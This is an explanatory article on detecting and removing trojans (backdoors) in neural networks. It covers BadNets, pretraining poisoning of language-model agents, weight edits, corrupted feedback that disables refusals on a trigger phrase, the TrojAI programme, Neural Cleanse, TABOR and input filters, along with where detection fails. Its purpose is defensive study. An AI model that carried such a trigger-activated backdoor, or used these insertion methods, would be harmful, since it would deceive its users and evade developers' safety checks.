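# Detecting and Removing Trojans in Neural Networks

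## What a neural-network trojan is, and what a defender can do about one

A neural-network trojan, also called a backdoor, is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. The standard example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), is a classifier for US road signs that labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it carries a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note.

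In that example, the yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target, the output the attacker wants the trigger to produce. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target, here 90.3% of stop signs with the square. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger, here 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the same network trained without the trojan. Stickers of a bomb and a flower worked slightly better than the square, with ASRs of 94.2% and 93.7%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The classifier labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

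A trigger can be a sticker, but it can also be a phrase in a text, a sepia tint over a whole photograph, or a patch that works only on one class of object or in one corner of the picture. The target behavior varies as much. An object detector may fail to mark one zebra in a herd, or a chatbot may answer a question correctly and then add an advertisement.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

Someone who buys or downloads a classifier usually checks it on a held-out set of labelled images and accepts it if its accuracy is high enough. None of those images contains the trigger, such as a yellow square, so the check measures only clean accuracy, which the attacker has taken care to preserve. Testing for the trojan directly would mean guessing the trigger, and the attacker could have chosen almost anything.

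The BadNets models were less accurate than a trojan-free network on clean speed-limit signs. The trojan-free network scored 88.3%, the yellow-square model 82.9%, and the bomb model 76.3%. But noticing this drop requires a trojan-free network for comparison, and people outsource training because they do not want to train one themselves.

Adapting the model to a new task did not remove the trojan either. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a trojaned US traffic-sign network on Swedish signs. The resulting network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. For a Swedish network adapted from a trojan-free US network, accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

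General benchmarks can also miss trojans in language models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained small language models from scratch on text that included 0.1% poisoned documents, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. Before that second stage, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, while the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%.

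### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. The attacker searches for a weakness the model already has, whereas a trojan attacker installs the weakness and picks the trigger in advance.

The distinction is clear from a model's history but much less clear from its behaviour. A patch that turns "stop" into "speed limit" could be either one, or it could merely expose a badly trained network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, describes this ambiguity as a persistent source of false alarms, because detectors flagged clean models that were just prone to error. The organisers tried to keep the two apart by training their test models to high accuracy and making them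 reasonably robust to adversarial examples, but the false alarms continued and the competing teams had to build filters for them.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a language model past its safety training. Here too, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and relies only on the wording of the prompt. The categories can overlap, though, because an attacker can plant a trojan that puts the model in a jailbroken state. Reese and colleagues cite research in which corrupted human feedback, the ratings that developers use to make a model helpful and safe, trained a model to stop refusing requests when a prompt contained a particular phrase.

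### How a trojan gets into a model

Poisoning the training data is the most common way to insert a trojan in the research literature, and BadNets used it. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the target, and the model learns the association during normal training. The attacker doesn't need to control the training run. Hu and colleagues assumed only that an outsider could get documents into the web text a developer collects, and their 4-billion-parameter agent reached an ASR of 92.7%. An attack counted as successful if any of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command, and the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. With a rare string as the trigger, the ASR was 10.5%. Both rates rose with model size across the three sizes tested, which is worrying, but the largest of those models is small by current standards.

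An attacker can also take an open-weight model, train it a little further to insert a trojan, and publish the result. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with coding agents, where the trojan's target is an action on the user's machine. The attack success rate reached 96.2%. Some of the resulting checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) beat the clean version on standard benchmarks, which would give people a reason to download them. This was a research demonstration, not an attack found in use, but it fits how people now obtain models. *Kerkoporta* also points out that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of trojans.

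An attacker with access to a network's weights can plant a trojan by editing them directly, without touching the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a trojan planted in an agent by changing fewer than ten neurons. The same research found that frontier AI agents can pick out the anomalous edits. Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen the technique in use.

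The remaining method is to alter the network's architecture, for instance by building in a malicious component. Reese and colleagues consider this easier to catch, since a buyer can compare the network's definition with the published design and ask about any difference. TrojAI left it out for that reason.

As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, a model with a trojan in its weights has learned a conditional rule, and its file holds only numbers, like any other model's. Malware scanners can find a harmful program hidden in a model file, but this kind of trojan is not malicious code in the usual sense.

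As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers outside the laboratory. They ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. This is limited reassurance, because they report that the methods perform worst on large language models.

### What a defender can inspect, and what each inspection requires

A defender can examine the training samples, the finished model, or the inputs that arrive while the model is running. Only the developer has the training samples, and a web-scale collection is too large for anyone to vet completely. Most buyers do have the finished model, so TrojAI concentrated on it. A filter that checks inputs at run time can look for the trigger itself, because the attacker must eventually include it in an input to use the trojan. But the filter has to work every time, since an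 attacker may need only one triggered input.

A defender who finds something suspicious can reject the input, discard the model or repair it. In the road-sign case, that means declining to classify the sign with the sticker, throwing the classifier away, or changing its weights until the sticker no longer matters. As a variant of rejection, the defender can clean the input, for example by blurring an image enough to spoil the trigger, and then let the model process it. The defender has to judge the individual input before rejecting it and the whole model before discarding it, but can repair a model without making either judgement if some loss of accuracy is acceptable.

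What a defender can do in practice depends mostly on access.

| Defence | Access it needs | What it often needs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Screening training samples | The training set and its labels | Some samples known to be clean |
| Analysing weights | The weights; no inputs | A reference model, or a collection of models already known to be clean or trojaned |
| Trigger inversion: searching by optimisation for an input change that forces one particular output | The weights, in most versions | Some clean inputs and a lot of computation |
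| Filtering inputs at run time | The inputs and the model's outputs, sometimes its internal activations | Clean inputs that show what normal responses look like |
| Repairing by pruning (setting chosen neurons or weights to zero) or further training | The weights, and the right to change them | Some clean data |

Clean data is usually the easiest of these to get. Several repair methods need little of it; one that Reese and colleagues describe uses 5% of the original clean training set. Neural Cleanse, an early defence for both detection and repair, also uses a small clean set.

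A reference model is a trusted model related to the suspect one, ideally the clean original it was fine-tuned from. The defender can subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's and look for anything unusual in the difference. Reese and colleagues found that this made detection significantly easier. The method doesn't help with a model trained from scratch, which starts from its own random weights and so has no original to subtract.

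Known trojaned models are the hardest item to obtain. Outside a research programme, defenders have to make their own. A detector trained on these learns the kinds of trojan its builder thought of, and a real attacker may use a different kind.

### TrojAI

Much of the evidence on how well these defences work comes from TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA wanted software that could detect trojans in a model quickly, accurately and robustly before anyone deployed it.

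The programme ran as a series of challenge rounds. For each round, the organisers trained a population of models, roughly half of them with trojans, and released some as a labelled training set so that research teams could build detectors. The teams submitted their software to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran it on a hidden test set from the same population, on machines without internet access, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, which let them improve their scores by trial and error. In many rounds, NIST kept a further holdout set to measure how much they had done this.

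The first round, in June 2020, resembled the BadNets example. It had 1,000 image classifiers for training detectors, 100 for testing them and 100 held out. The images in the early rounds were synthetic, with a traffic sign laid over a background such as a street scene and a coloured polygon as the trigger. Later rounds used text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models of up to 9 billion parameters, bringing the total to 19,264 models. The organisers also reduced the training sets, in some rounds to one clean and one trojaned model, partly to test whether detectors would work on models they were not built for.

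At first the task was only to detect trojans. IARPA extended the programme in 2022 to include repair, and dedicated repair rounds followed in June 2024 for image classifiers and October 2024 for language models. Repair was added largely because discarding a suspect large language model wastes an enormous amount of computation, whereas discarding a road-sign classifier is only a nuisance. Reese and colleagues concluded that discarding such a large model was often impractical. They also cite theoretical work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that repair might avoid some of the difficulty of perfect detection. However, repair always reduces accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model was clean, and it may leave part of the trojan in place.

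### Scoring detection and repair

A detector typically gives each model a score, with higher scores for more suspicious models. ROC-AUC, the usual summary of how good those scores are, is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Ten trojaned models and ten clean ones, for example, make 100 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. If the trojaned model scores higher in 87 of those pairs, the ROC-AUC is 0.87. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

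TrojAI first ranked teams by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so teams spent a good deal of effort adjusting their probabilities and clipping them away from 0 and 1. Switching to ROC-AUC put the emphasis back on telling trojaned models from clean ones.

ROC-AUC doesn't indicate where to set the alarm threshold or account for how rare trojans are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. About 95% of its alarms are correct if half the tested models are trojaned, but fewer than 2% are correct if only one model in a thousand is trojaned.

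For repair, TrojAI devised a score called fidelity, which multiplies the fraction of the ASR that the repair removed by the fraction of clean accuracy that it kept:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose a repair lowers the road-sign classifier's ASR from 0.95 to 0.10 and its clean accuracy from 0.90 to 0.85. The first factor is (0.95 − 0.10)/0.95, or about 0.895, and the second is 0.85/0.90, or about 0.944. Fidelity is their product, about 0.845. For language models, where "accuracy" has no single meaning, TrojAI instead used the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

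A clean model has no ASR to reduce, so TrojAI sets the first factor to 1, and fidelity is the share of its original accuracy that the model keeps. The same drop from 0.90 to 0.85 on a clean model would score 0.944. The metric therefore penalizes methods that harm clean models, which is appropriate because a defender who repairs models without first checking them for trojans will mostly be repairing clean ones.

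Because of this rule, average fidelity is hard to interpret without the remaining ASR. Software that changes nothing scores 0 on every trojaned model and 1 on every clean one, so it would average 0.5 in a round with equal numbers of each. In the October 2024 language-model round, the organisers' example submission averaged 0.455, even though triggers still succeeded 76% of the time on the trojaned models.

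## Neural Cleanse: one method from detection to repair

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first defences that could both detect a trojan in an image classifier and repair the model. For each output label, the defender searches for the smallest change to an image that forces that label. If one label needs a far smaller change than the rest, the defender treats that change as a reconstruction of the attacker's trigger and uses it to repair the model. The method needs neither the poisoned training data nor a reference model.

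The tests date from 2019 and used classifiers that are tiny by current standards, but trigger inversion, the search at the centre of the method, has remained useful. Reese and colleagues report that inversion methods reached acceptable scores in more than half of TrojAI's rounds, and many later methods keep the same basic search but change what it optimises.

### A trojan as a shortcut

Making a clean road-sign classifier label every stop sign, yield sign and warning sign as "speed limit" takes a large change to the images, but a small yellow square is enough for the BadNets classifier. Wang and colleagues describe the trojan as a shortcut from anywhere in the space of images to the target label.

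They turn this into a claim about sizes. Let $\delta_i$ be the size of the smallest single change that moves images of every other class to label $i$. If an attacker has planted a trigger $T$ with target $t$, then

$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i$$

The first inequality holds almost by definition. The trigger is itself a change that sends every image to the target, so the smallest such change can't be larger than the trigger. The second inequality assumes that the attacker kept the trigger small to avoid notice, and that no other label can be reached with a comparably small change. Several of the method's failures occur when these assumptions don't hold.

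### Searching for the smallest trigger

The search describes a candidate trigger with two arrays. The pattern $\Delta$ holds colours, and the mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which controls how far the pattern replaces the original image. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and colour channel $c$, the altered image is

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

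A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, 1 replaces it with the trigger's pixel, and anything in between blends the two. Attackers mostly use masks of 0s and 1s, but the in-between values let the defender improve the mask by gradient descent.

For each label $y_t$, the defender then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the model $f$ gives the altered images the label $y_t$. The second is the sum of the mask values, so a solid 4 × 4 square counts as 16. Without this penalty, the search could simply paint a picture of the target class over the whole image.

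The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the candidate trigger works on more than 99% of the clean images. Every label therefore gets a working trigger, whether or not anyone planted a trojan, so the labels can be compared only by the size of their masks.

Searching every label of a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours, or 14.6 seconds per label. For the most complex models in the study, a full search could take 17 days. But the ranking of labels by mask size settles after about ten iterations, so the defender can stop there for most labels and finish the search only for the 100 most suspicious and 100 random ones. On the face-recognition model, this cut the time to 1.3 hours and still found the right label.

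### Picking out the odd label

To decide whether the smallest mask is suspiciously small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The defender finds the median mask size, measures how far each label's mask lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. A label whose mask has size $s$ then gets the anomaly score

$$\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

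The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The test flags any label that scores above 2 and has a mask smaller than the median, since an unusually large mask only means that the label is hard to reach.

Suppose a model has ten labels, with mask sizes of 100, 95, 110, 105, 98, 102, 90, 108, 97 and 20. The median is 99. The distances from it are 1, 4, 11, 6, 1, 3, 9, 9, 2 and 79, and their median is 5. The last label scores 79 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 10.7, while no other label scores above 1.5. A test based on the mean and standard deviation would give the last label only about 2.9, because the outlier lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

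### Detection results on six models

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six trojaned models. They made four themselves by poisoning training data, as in BadNets. One of these recognised handwritten digits (MNIST), one recognised German traffic signs (GTSRB) and two recognised faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering about 1% of the image.

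The other two models, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, recognised faces, and their triggers covered 7% of the image. Both came from the research behind a different attack, Trojan Attack, which ties the trigger to particular neurons in a model that is already trained.

In all six models, the label with the smallest mask scored above 3, while no label in the clean versions reached 2. The result was the same when the defender searched with only half of the test images instead of the training set. However, six models are too few to estimate an error rate, and each had only one infected label, meaning a label that a trojan targets.

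The test also flagged 23 uninfected labels in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square. If mask sizes are normally distributed, a cutoff of 2 would flag about 29 of YouTube Face's 1,283 labels by chance, so 23 isn't surprising, although the test flagged none in the clean version of the same model. Wang and colleagues consider these errors harmless because repairing the extra labels reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

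The recovered triggers all worked at least 97.5% of the time, but they didn't always resemble the real ones. The last column below shows the overlap between the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that the recovered trigger excites most and the 1% that the real trigger excites most. The overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, so 1 would mean identical sets.

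| Model | Labels | Size of real trigger | Size of recovered trigger | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the original white square and looked roughly like it. In the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered trigger was in a different place from the original, looked different and was less than a sixth of its size. These differences don't matter for detection, since a smaller mask is easier to flag, but they matter a great deal for repair.

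### When many labels are infected

The outlier test assumes that most labels are clean. Suppose five of the ten labels are infected, with mask sizes of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, and the clean ones have sizes of 95, 98, 100, 102 and 105. The median falls between the two groups, at 58.5. Every label is far from it, so the MAD is 39.5 and the denominator is about 58.6. The infected labels score between 0.62 and 0.69, and no label reaches 1. The test therefore flags none of them, even though the two groups are obvious from the list.

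In this simple example, detection fails abruptly. If only four labels were infected, with sizes of 18, 20, 21 and 22, and the sixth clean label had a size of 101, all four would score above 7. In real models, detection fails at a smaller share of infected labels, probably because the masks of clean labels vary more in size. On GTSRB, Wang and colleagues found detection very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. The limit was 3 of 10 on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face. *PoisHygiene* (2020), which proposed a rival detector, also found that Neural Cleanse flagged no infected traffic-sign labels when there were 12 or more.

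How much this matters depends on the attacker. Wang and colleagues argue that planting many trojans in one model risks exposing the attacker. *PoisHygiene* argues that attackers are likely to infect many labels precisely because doing so defeats detection. The second argument seems stronger if the attacker knows which test the defender will run.

In these models, the search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected label, and in GTSRB all the infected labels had smaller masks than the clean ones. A cautious defender could inspect the recovered triggers or repair every label. When all 43 GTSRB labels were infected, repairing all of them reduced the average ASR to 2.83%.

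The outlier test cannot flag either label in a model that has only two, such as a test for a disease. The median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both labels are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. Each label therefore scores 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however different the sizes are.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, avoid the comparison between labels. Their defender takes one clean image, finds a minimal change that flips its label, and checks how many other images from the same class that change also flips. The average over all the images is the "expected transferability", or ET. It satisfies

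$$\text{ET} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}})$$

For two random images, $P_{\text{both}}$ is the chance that the change made for each image also flips the other, and $P_{\text{neither}}$ is the chance that neither change does. In a clean model, a minimal change made for one image rarely works on another, so ET normally stays below 1/2. In a trojaned model, the trigger works on both images and pushes ET above 1/2. The same threshold applies to every dataset, and each label can be judged separately.

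Xiang and colleagues used Neural Cleanse's search to find the changes, with just 20 clean images per class. They fully identified the infected labels in 103 of 105 two-label models with patch triggers and wrongly flagged 14 of 145 clean models.

Large triggers cause a different failure because they break the assumption that an unusually small change to an input is enough to reach the target label. As Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on GTSRB, the recovered mask also grew. Once the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels on a 32 × 32 image, the mask's size no longer stood out from those of clean labels. *PoisHygiene* tested a trigger that spreads faint random noise over the whole image, and Neural Cleanse missed it at every transparency level tested.

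### Three repairs from one recovered trigger

All three repairs that Wang and colleagues propose start from the recovered trigger. For the first two, the defender runs clean images through the model with and without the trigger, then ranks the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more active the trigger makes them. The attack still works when all but the top 1% of these neurons are set to zero.

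**Filtering.** The defender averages the activations of those top neurons for each incoming image and rejects the image if the average is too high. In GTSRB, the average was about 43 for clean images, 270 for images with the recovered trigger and 304 for images with the real one. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images in each BadNets model, and 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models. Rejecting one clean image in twenty is a serious drawback for many uses, but when the threshold was set to reject fewer, the filter missed many more triggered images in the Trojan Attack models. The filter does not change the model, so Wang and colleagues present it mainly as a way to gain time for a proper repair.

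The defender prunes the network by setting the top-ranked neurons to zero, one after another, until the recovered trigger stops working. On GTSRB, the defender had to prune about 30% of the layer's neurons, because lower-ranked neurons can also carry the trojan once the top ones are gone. The attack success rate fell from 97.4% to nearly zero, and clean accuracy fell by 5.06 percentage points.

Pruning did worse on YouTube Face, where an ASR of 1.6% cost 16 points of accuracy, from 97.55% to 81.4%. The layer had only 160 neurons, and many of them served both the trojan and normal recognition. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead solved this. It brought the ASR below 1% in all four BadNets models, removed at most 8% of the neurons and cost less than 0.8% of accuracy. But the defender has to find the right layer by trial and error. (Pruning can also work without a recovered trigger,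 by ranking neurons in other ways.)

To make the model unlearn the trigger, the defender takes 10% of the original clean training data, stamps the recovered trigger onto a fifth of those images, keeps the correct labels, and trains the model for one pass through this data. This teaches the model that a stop sign with the trigger is still a stop sign. For PubFig, Wang and colleagues used the whole training set because it was so small.

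| Model | ASR before | ASR after unlearning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after unlearning | ASR after training on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 98.54% | 97.69% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 96.51% | 92.91% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 97.50% | 97.90% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 95.69% | 97.38% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 70.80% | 79.20% | 10.91% |
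| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 71.40% | 78.80% | 0.00% |

Unlearning was the best of the three repairs. Its TrojAI fidelity score on YouTube Face would be 0.93, compared with 0.82 for pruning the second-to-last layer. Accuracy rose in the Trojan Attack models because the attack had lowered it from the clean original's 77.2%.

The last column of the table is a control, in which the models were trained for one pass on clean images without any trigger. This barely weakened the trojan in the BadNets models, so their repair clearly depended on the recovered trigger. In the Trojan Attack models, clean images alone removed most or all of the trojan.

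One round of unlearning removes only the trigger that the search found. When Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for the same GTSRB label, each in a different position, the first round removed only one. After three rounds of detection and repair, each trigger's ASR was below 5%.

### How a wrong trigger spoils the repair

Pruning failed to remove the Trojan from Trojan Square because the recovered trigger excited different neurons from the real one. After Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons, the recovered trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender, who wouldn't have the real trigger, would have seen only the first number and concluded that the repair had nearly succeeded.

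Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, investigated why recovered triggers differ from the attacker's. They planted a 3 × 3 trigger in an image classifier and ran the search repeatedly from different random starting points. The recovered triggers varied widely, and many worked better than the original. They concluded that a trojaned model responds to a range of patterns, not just the exact one the attacker used. For instance, a model with a checkerboard trigger also responded to that checkerboard with black and white swapped. A search that returns a single pattern can land anywhere in that range, and training the model to ignore that pattern may leave the others working.

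Qiao and colleagues then measured the effect on repair, using 51 black-and-white triggers with initial ASRs of 92.3% to 99.8%. Retraining the trojaned model on a single trigger, recovered with a simplified version of Neural Cleanse's search, reduced the real trigger's ASR to between 2.4% and 51.4%. They also trained a small network to generate the whole range of working patterns, and retraining the trojaned model on samples from it reduced the ASR to between 1.2% and 5.9%. This was close to the best possible result, since retraining on the real trigger gave 2.4% on average. However, their method required the trigger's approximate size, which a real defender wouldn't know.

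In a broader test, *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) gave the defender 1% of the clean training data and allowed accuracy to fall by at most two points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, repairing the model with the trigger Neural Cleanse recovered lowered the ASR of a BadNets patch from 100% to 13%. The ASR fell only from 94% to 72% for a pattern blended faintly into the picture, and from 98% to 95% for a trigger crafted as an adversarial example.

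On ImageNet, which has larger images and 1,000 classes, even the BadNets patch kept an ASR of 83%. Further training on the same clean images without the trigger, but with a penalty on large weights, reduced it to 23%. So repair worked worse with the recovered trigger than without one, although each figure comes from a single run. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that in larger models, Neural Cleanse often detected the trojan but failed to reconstruct the trigger. In smaller models, it often missed the trojan but reconstructed the trigger well when it did detect one. Correctly detecting a trojan is therefore poor evidence that the recovered trigger is good enough for repair.

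### False alarms and TABOR

The search can also find a small, effective trigger for a label that nobody attacked. In one of Lukas and Kerschbaum's CIFAR-10 models, the pattern it recovered for "airplane" looked like an airplane. Even clean networks have such patterns, called universal adversarial perturbations, which push almost any image towards one label. The search minimises the same quantity for these patterns as for planted triggers, so it can return either.

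Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to deal with this in *TABOR*. They ran Neural Cleanse on a clean traffic-sign classifier, and it reported a trojan. When they planted trojans of various sizes, shapes and positions, it often missed them. This conflicts with the earlier GTSRB test, in which Neural Cleanse detected white-square triggers up to 14 × 14 pixels. The two groups may have trained their models differently.

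Looking at the wrong triggers, Guo and colleagues noticed that some were scattered dots, some were far too large, and some covered the sign itself. Even correct ones often spilled over the edges of the real trigger. TABOR adds a penalty to the search for each of these problems:

- a penalty on large triggers, which also counts any colour left outside the mask
- a penalty on scattered triggers, based on differences between neighbouring mask values
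- a penalty if the model fails to recognise the image once the trigger's area has been cut out, which suggests that the trigger was hiding the sign
- a penalty if the trigger alone, without the rest of the image, fails to produce the target, which strips away pixels that contribute nothing

TABOR still uses the median-deviation test, but replaces mask size with a score that combines these properties:

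$$A = \log(\text{size}) + \log(\text{scatter}) - \log(a_{\text{attack}}) - \log(a_{\text{crop}}) - \log(a_{\text{alone}})$$

Here $a_{\text{attack}}$ is how often the recovered trigger works, $a_{\text{crop}}$ is the accuracy after the trigger's area is cut out, and $a_{\text{alone}}$ is how often the trigger alone produces the target. A planted trigger should be compact and have high values for all three, which gives it a low score.

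Guo and colleagues report that in every setting TABOR correctly judged whether a trojan was present, though it typically flagged some uninfected labels along with the real target. The triggers it recovered also matched the real ones more closely than Neural Cleanse's did. They measured the overlap between the recovered and real trigger areas with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Over 20 trojaned traffic-sign models, it averaged 0.64 for TABOR and 0.45 for Neural Cleanse. On ImageNet, Neural Cleanse never recovered more than 13.5% of the real trigger's area, and TABOR recovered more than Neural Cleanse in 19 of 20 models.

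The improvement depends on stronger assumptions about the attacker. Guo and colleagues considered only simple shapes and common symbols in the corner of an image, and TABOR's penalties favour that kind of trigger. TABOR would treat a watermark spread over the picture as one of the false alarms it was built to discard.

The original problem also persists in newer models. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applied Neural Cleanse to versions of CLIP (a model that matches images with text) that developers had adapted by tuning only the prompt. The search produced triggers with a high ASR for every class in both clean and trojaned models, and Neural Cleanse could not tell the models apart.

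## Flagging and filtering suspicious inputs

Filters search the training set or run-time inputs for samples in which the attacker has placed the trigger, whereas Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger itself.

Most filters depend on the observation that a trojaned model can give a clean input and a tampered one the same label for different reasons. The BadNets classifier, for example, gives the label "speed limit" both to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a yellow square sticker. It bases the first label on the sign's shape and digits, and the second on the sticker. This difference is not visible in the label, but it may appear in the activations, which are the numbers that the model's neurons produce while it processes an image.

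### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to check training sets. The defender first trains a model on the untrusted data, including any poisoned samples, then runs every training sample through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. The defender then sorts the samples by label, reduces each sample's activations to ten numbers, and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split each label's samples into two groups. For the "speed limit" label, one group should hold the real speed-limit signs and the other the stop signs with stickers.

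K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean label, so the defender still has to decide whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three checks:

- comparing the sizes of the groups, since an attacker usually poisons only a small part of a class
- computing the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are
- training a new model without the suspect group and seeing how it labels the removed samples

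The most reliable check was to retrain the model without the suspicious samples and then use it to classify them. A model that wasn't trained on the stickered stop signs doesn't learn to label them as speed limits. Chen and colleagues divided the number of removed samples that the retrained model assigned to their training label by the number it assigned to the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for the ten poisoned classes they examined and at least 3.5 for the clean versions.

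The checks that needed less computation gave overlapping results for poisoned and clean classes. Silhouette scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. A warning-sign class with 30% poisoned data split into groups of 29% and 71%, while a clean digit class split into groups of 30% and 70%.

When poison made up 10% of each class of handwritten digits, the clustering put 99.97% of the samples in the right group. Clustering the raw pixels got only 58.6% right, so the signal comes from what the model has learned. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on film reviews with 10%. The trigger in the film reviews was a made-up word at the end of positive reviews labeled "negative". That word appeared among the main terms of the smaller group, where a person reading a summary would notice it.

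The defender can then delete the poisoned samples and retrain from scratch, or correct their labels and continue training. On the digits, continued training took 14 passes through the relabeled samples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full data. Error rates on a mixture of clean and triggered digits fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each sample a score instead of assigning it to a group. For all the samples with one label, let $R(x_i)$ be the activations of sample $x_i$ at a late layer, written as a vector, and let $\bar{R}$ be their mean. The defender subtracts the mean from every vector and finds the direction $v$ along which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector. Each sample's anomaly score is its squared projection onto that direction:

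$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender then removes the highest-scoring samples from each class and retrains the model from scratch. To leave a margin, the method removes one and a half times as many samples as the attacker could have poisoned, so the defender needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples.

Suppose poisoned samples make up 5% of a class, the clean and poisoned groups each have a variance of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 11 apart. The variance of the whole class is $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 11^2$, or about 6.7, along the line joining the centres and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so $v$ points along that line. The class mean lies 0.55 from the clean centre and 10.45 from the poisoned one. A sample at the clean centre therefore scores about 0.3, and one at the poisoned centre scores about 109.

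Tran and colleagues proved that the score separates the two groups if

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}}\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where the $\mu$ terms are the centres, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. With $\sigma = 1$, the centres must be about 11 apart when $\varepsilon$ is 5%, but more than 24 apart when it is 1%. A handful of poisoned samples hardly changes the overall variation, so they have to lie further out to stand out. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, and Tran and colleagues describe its constant as somewhat arbitrary.

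They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, each with a small trigger (a single pixel, an X or an L). In most runs, 250 images were enough for an ASR above 90%. The filter often removed every poisoned image. After retraining, the ASR was never more than 1.5 percentage points above the rate for a model trained only on clean data, and clean accuracy stayed above 92%.

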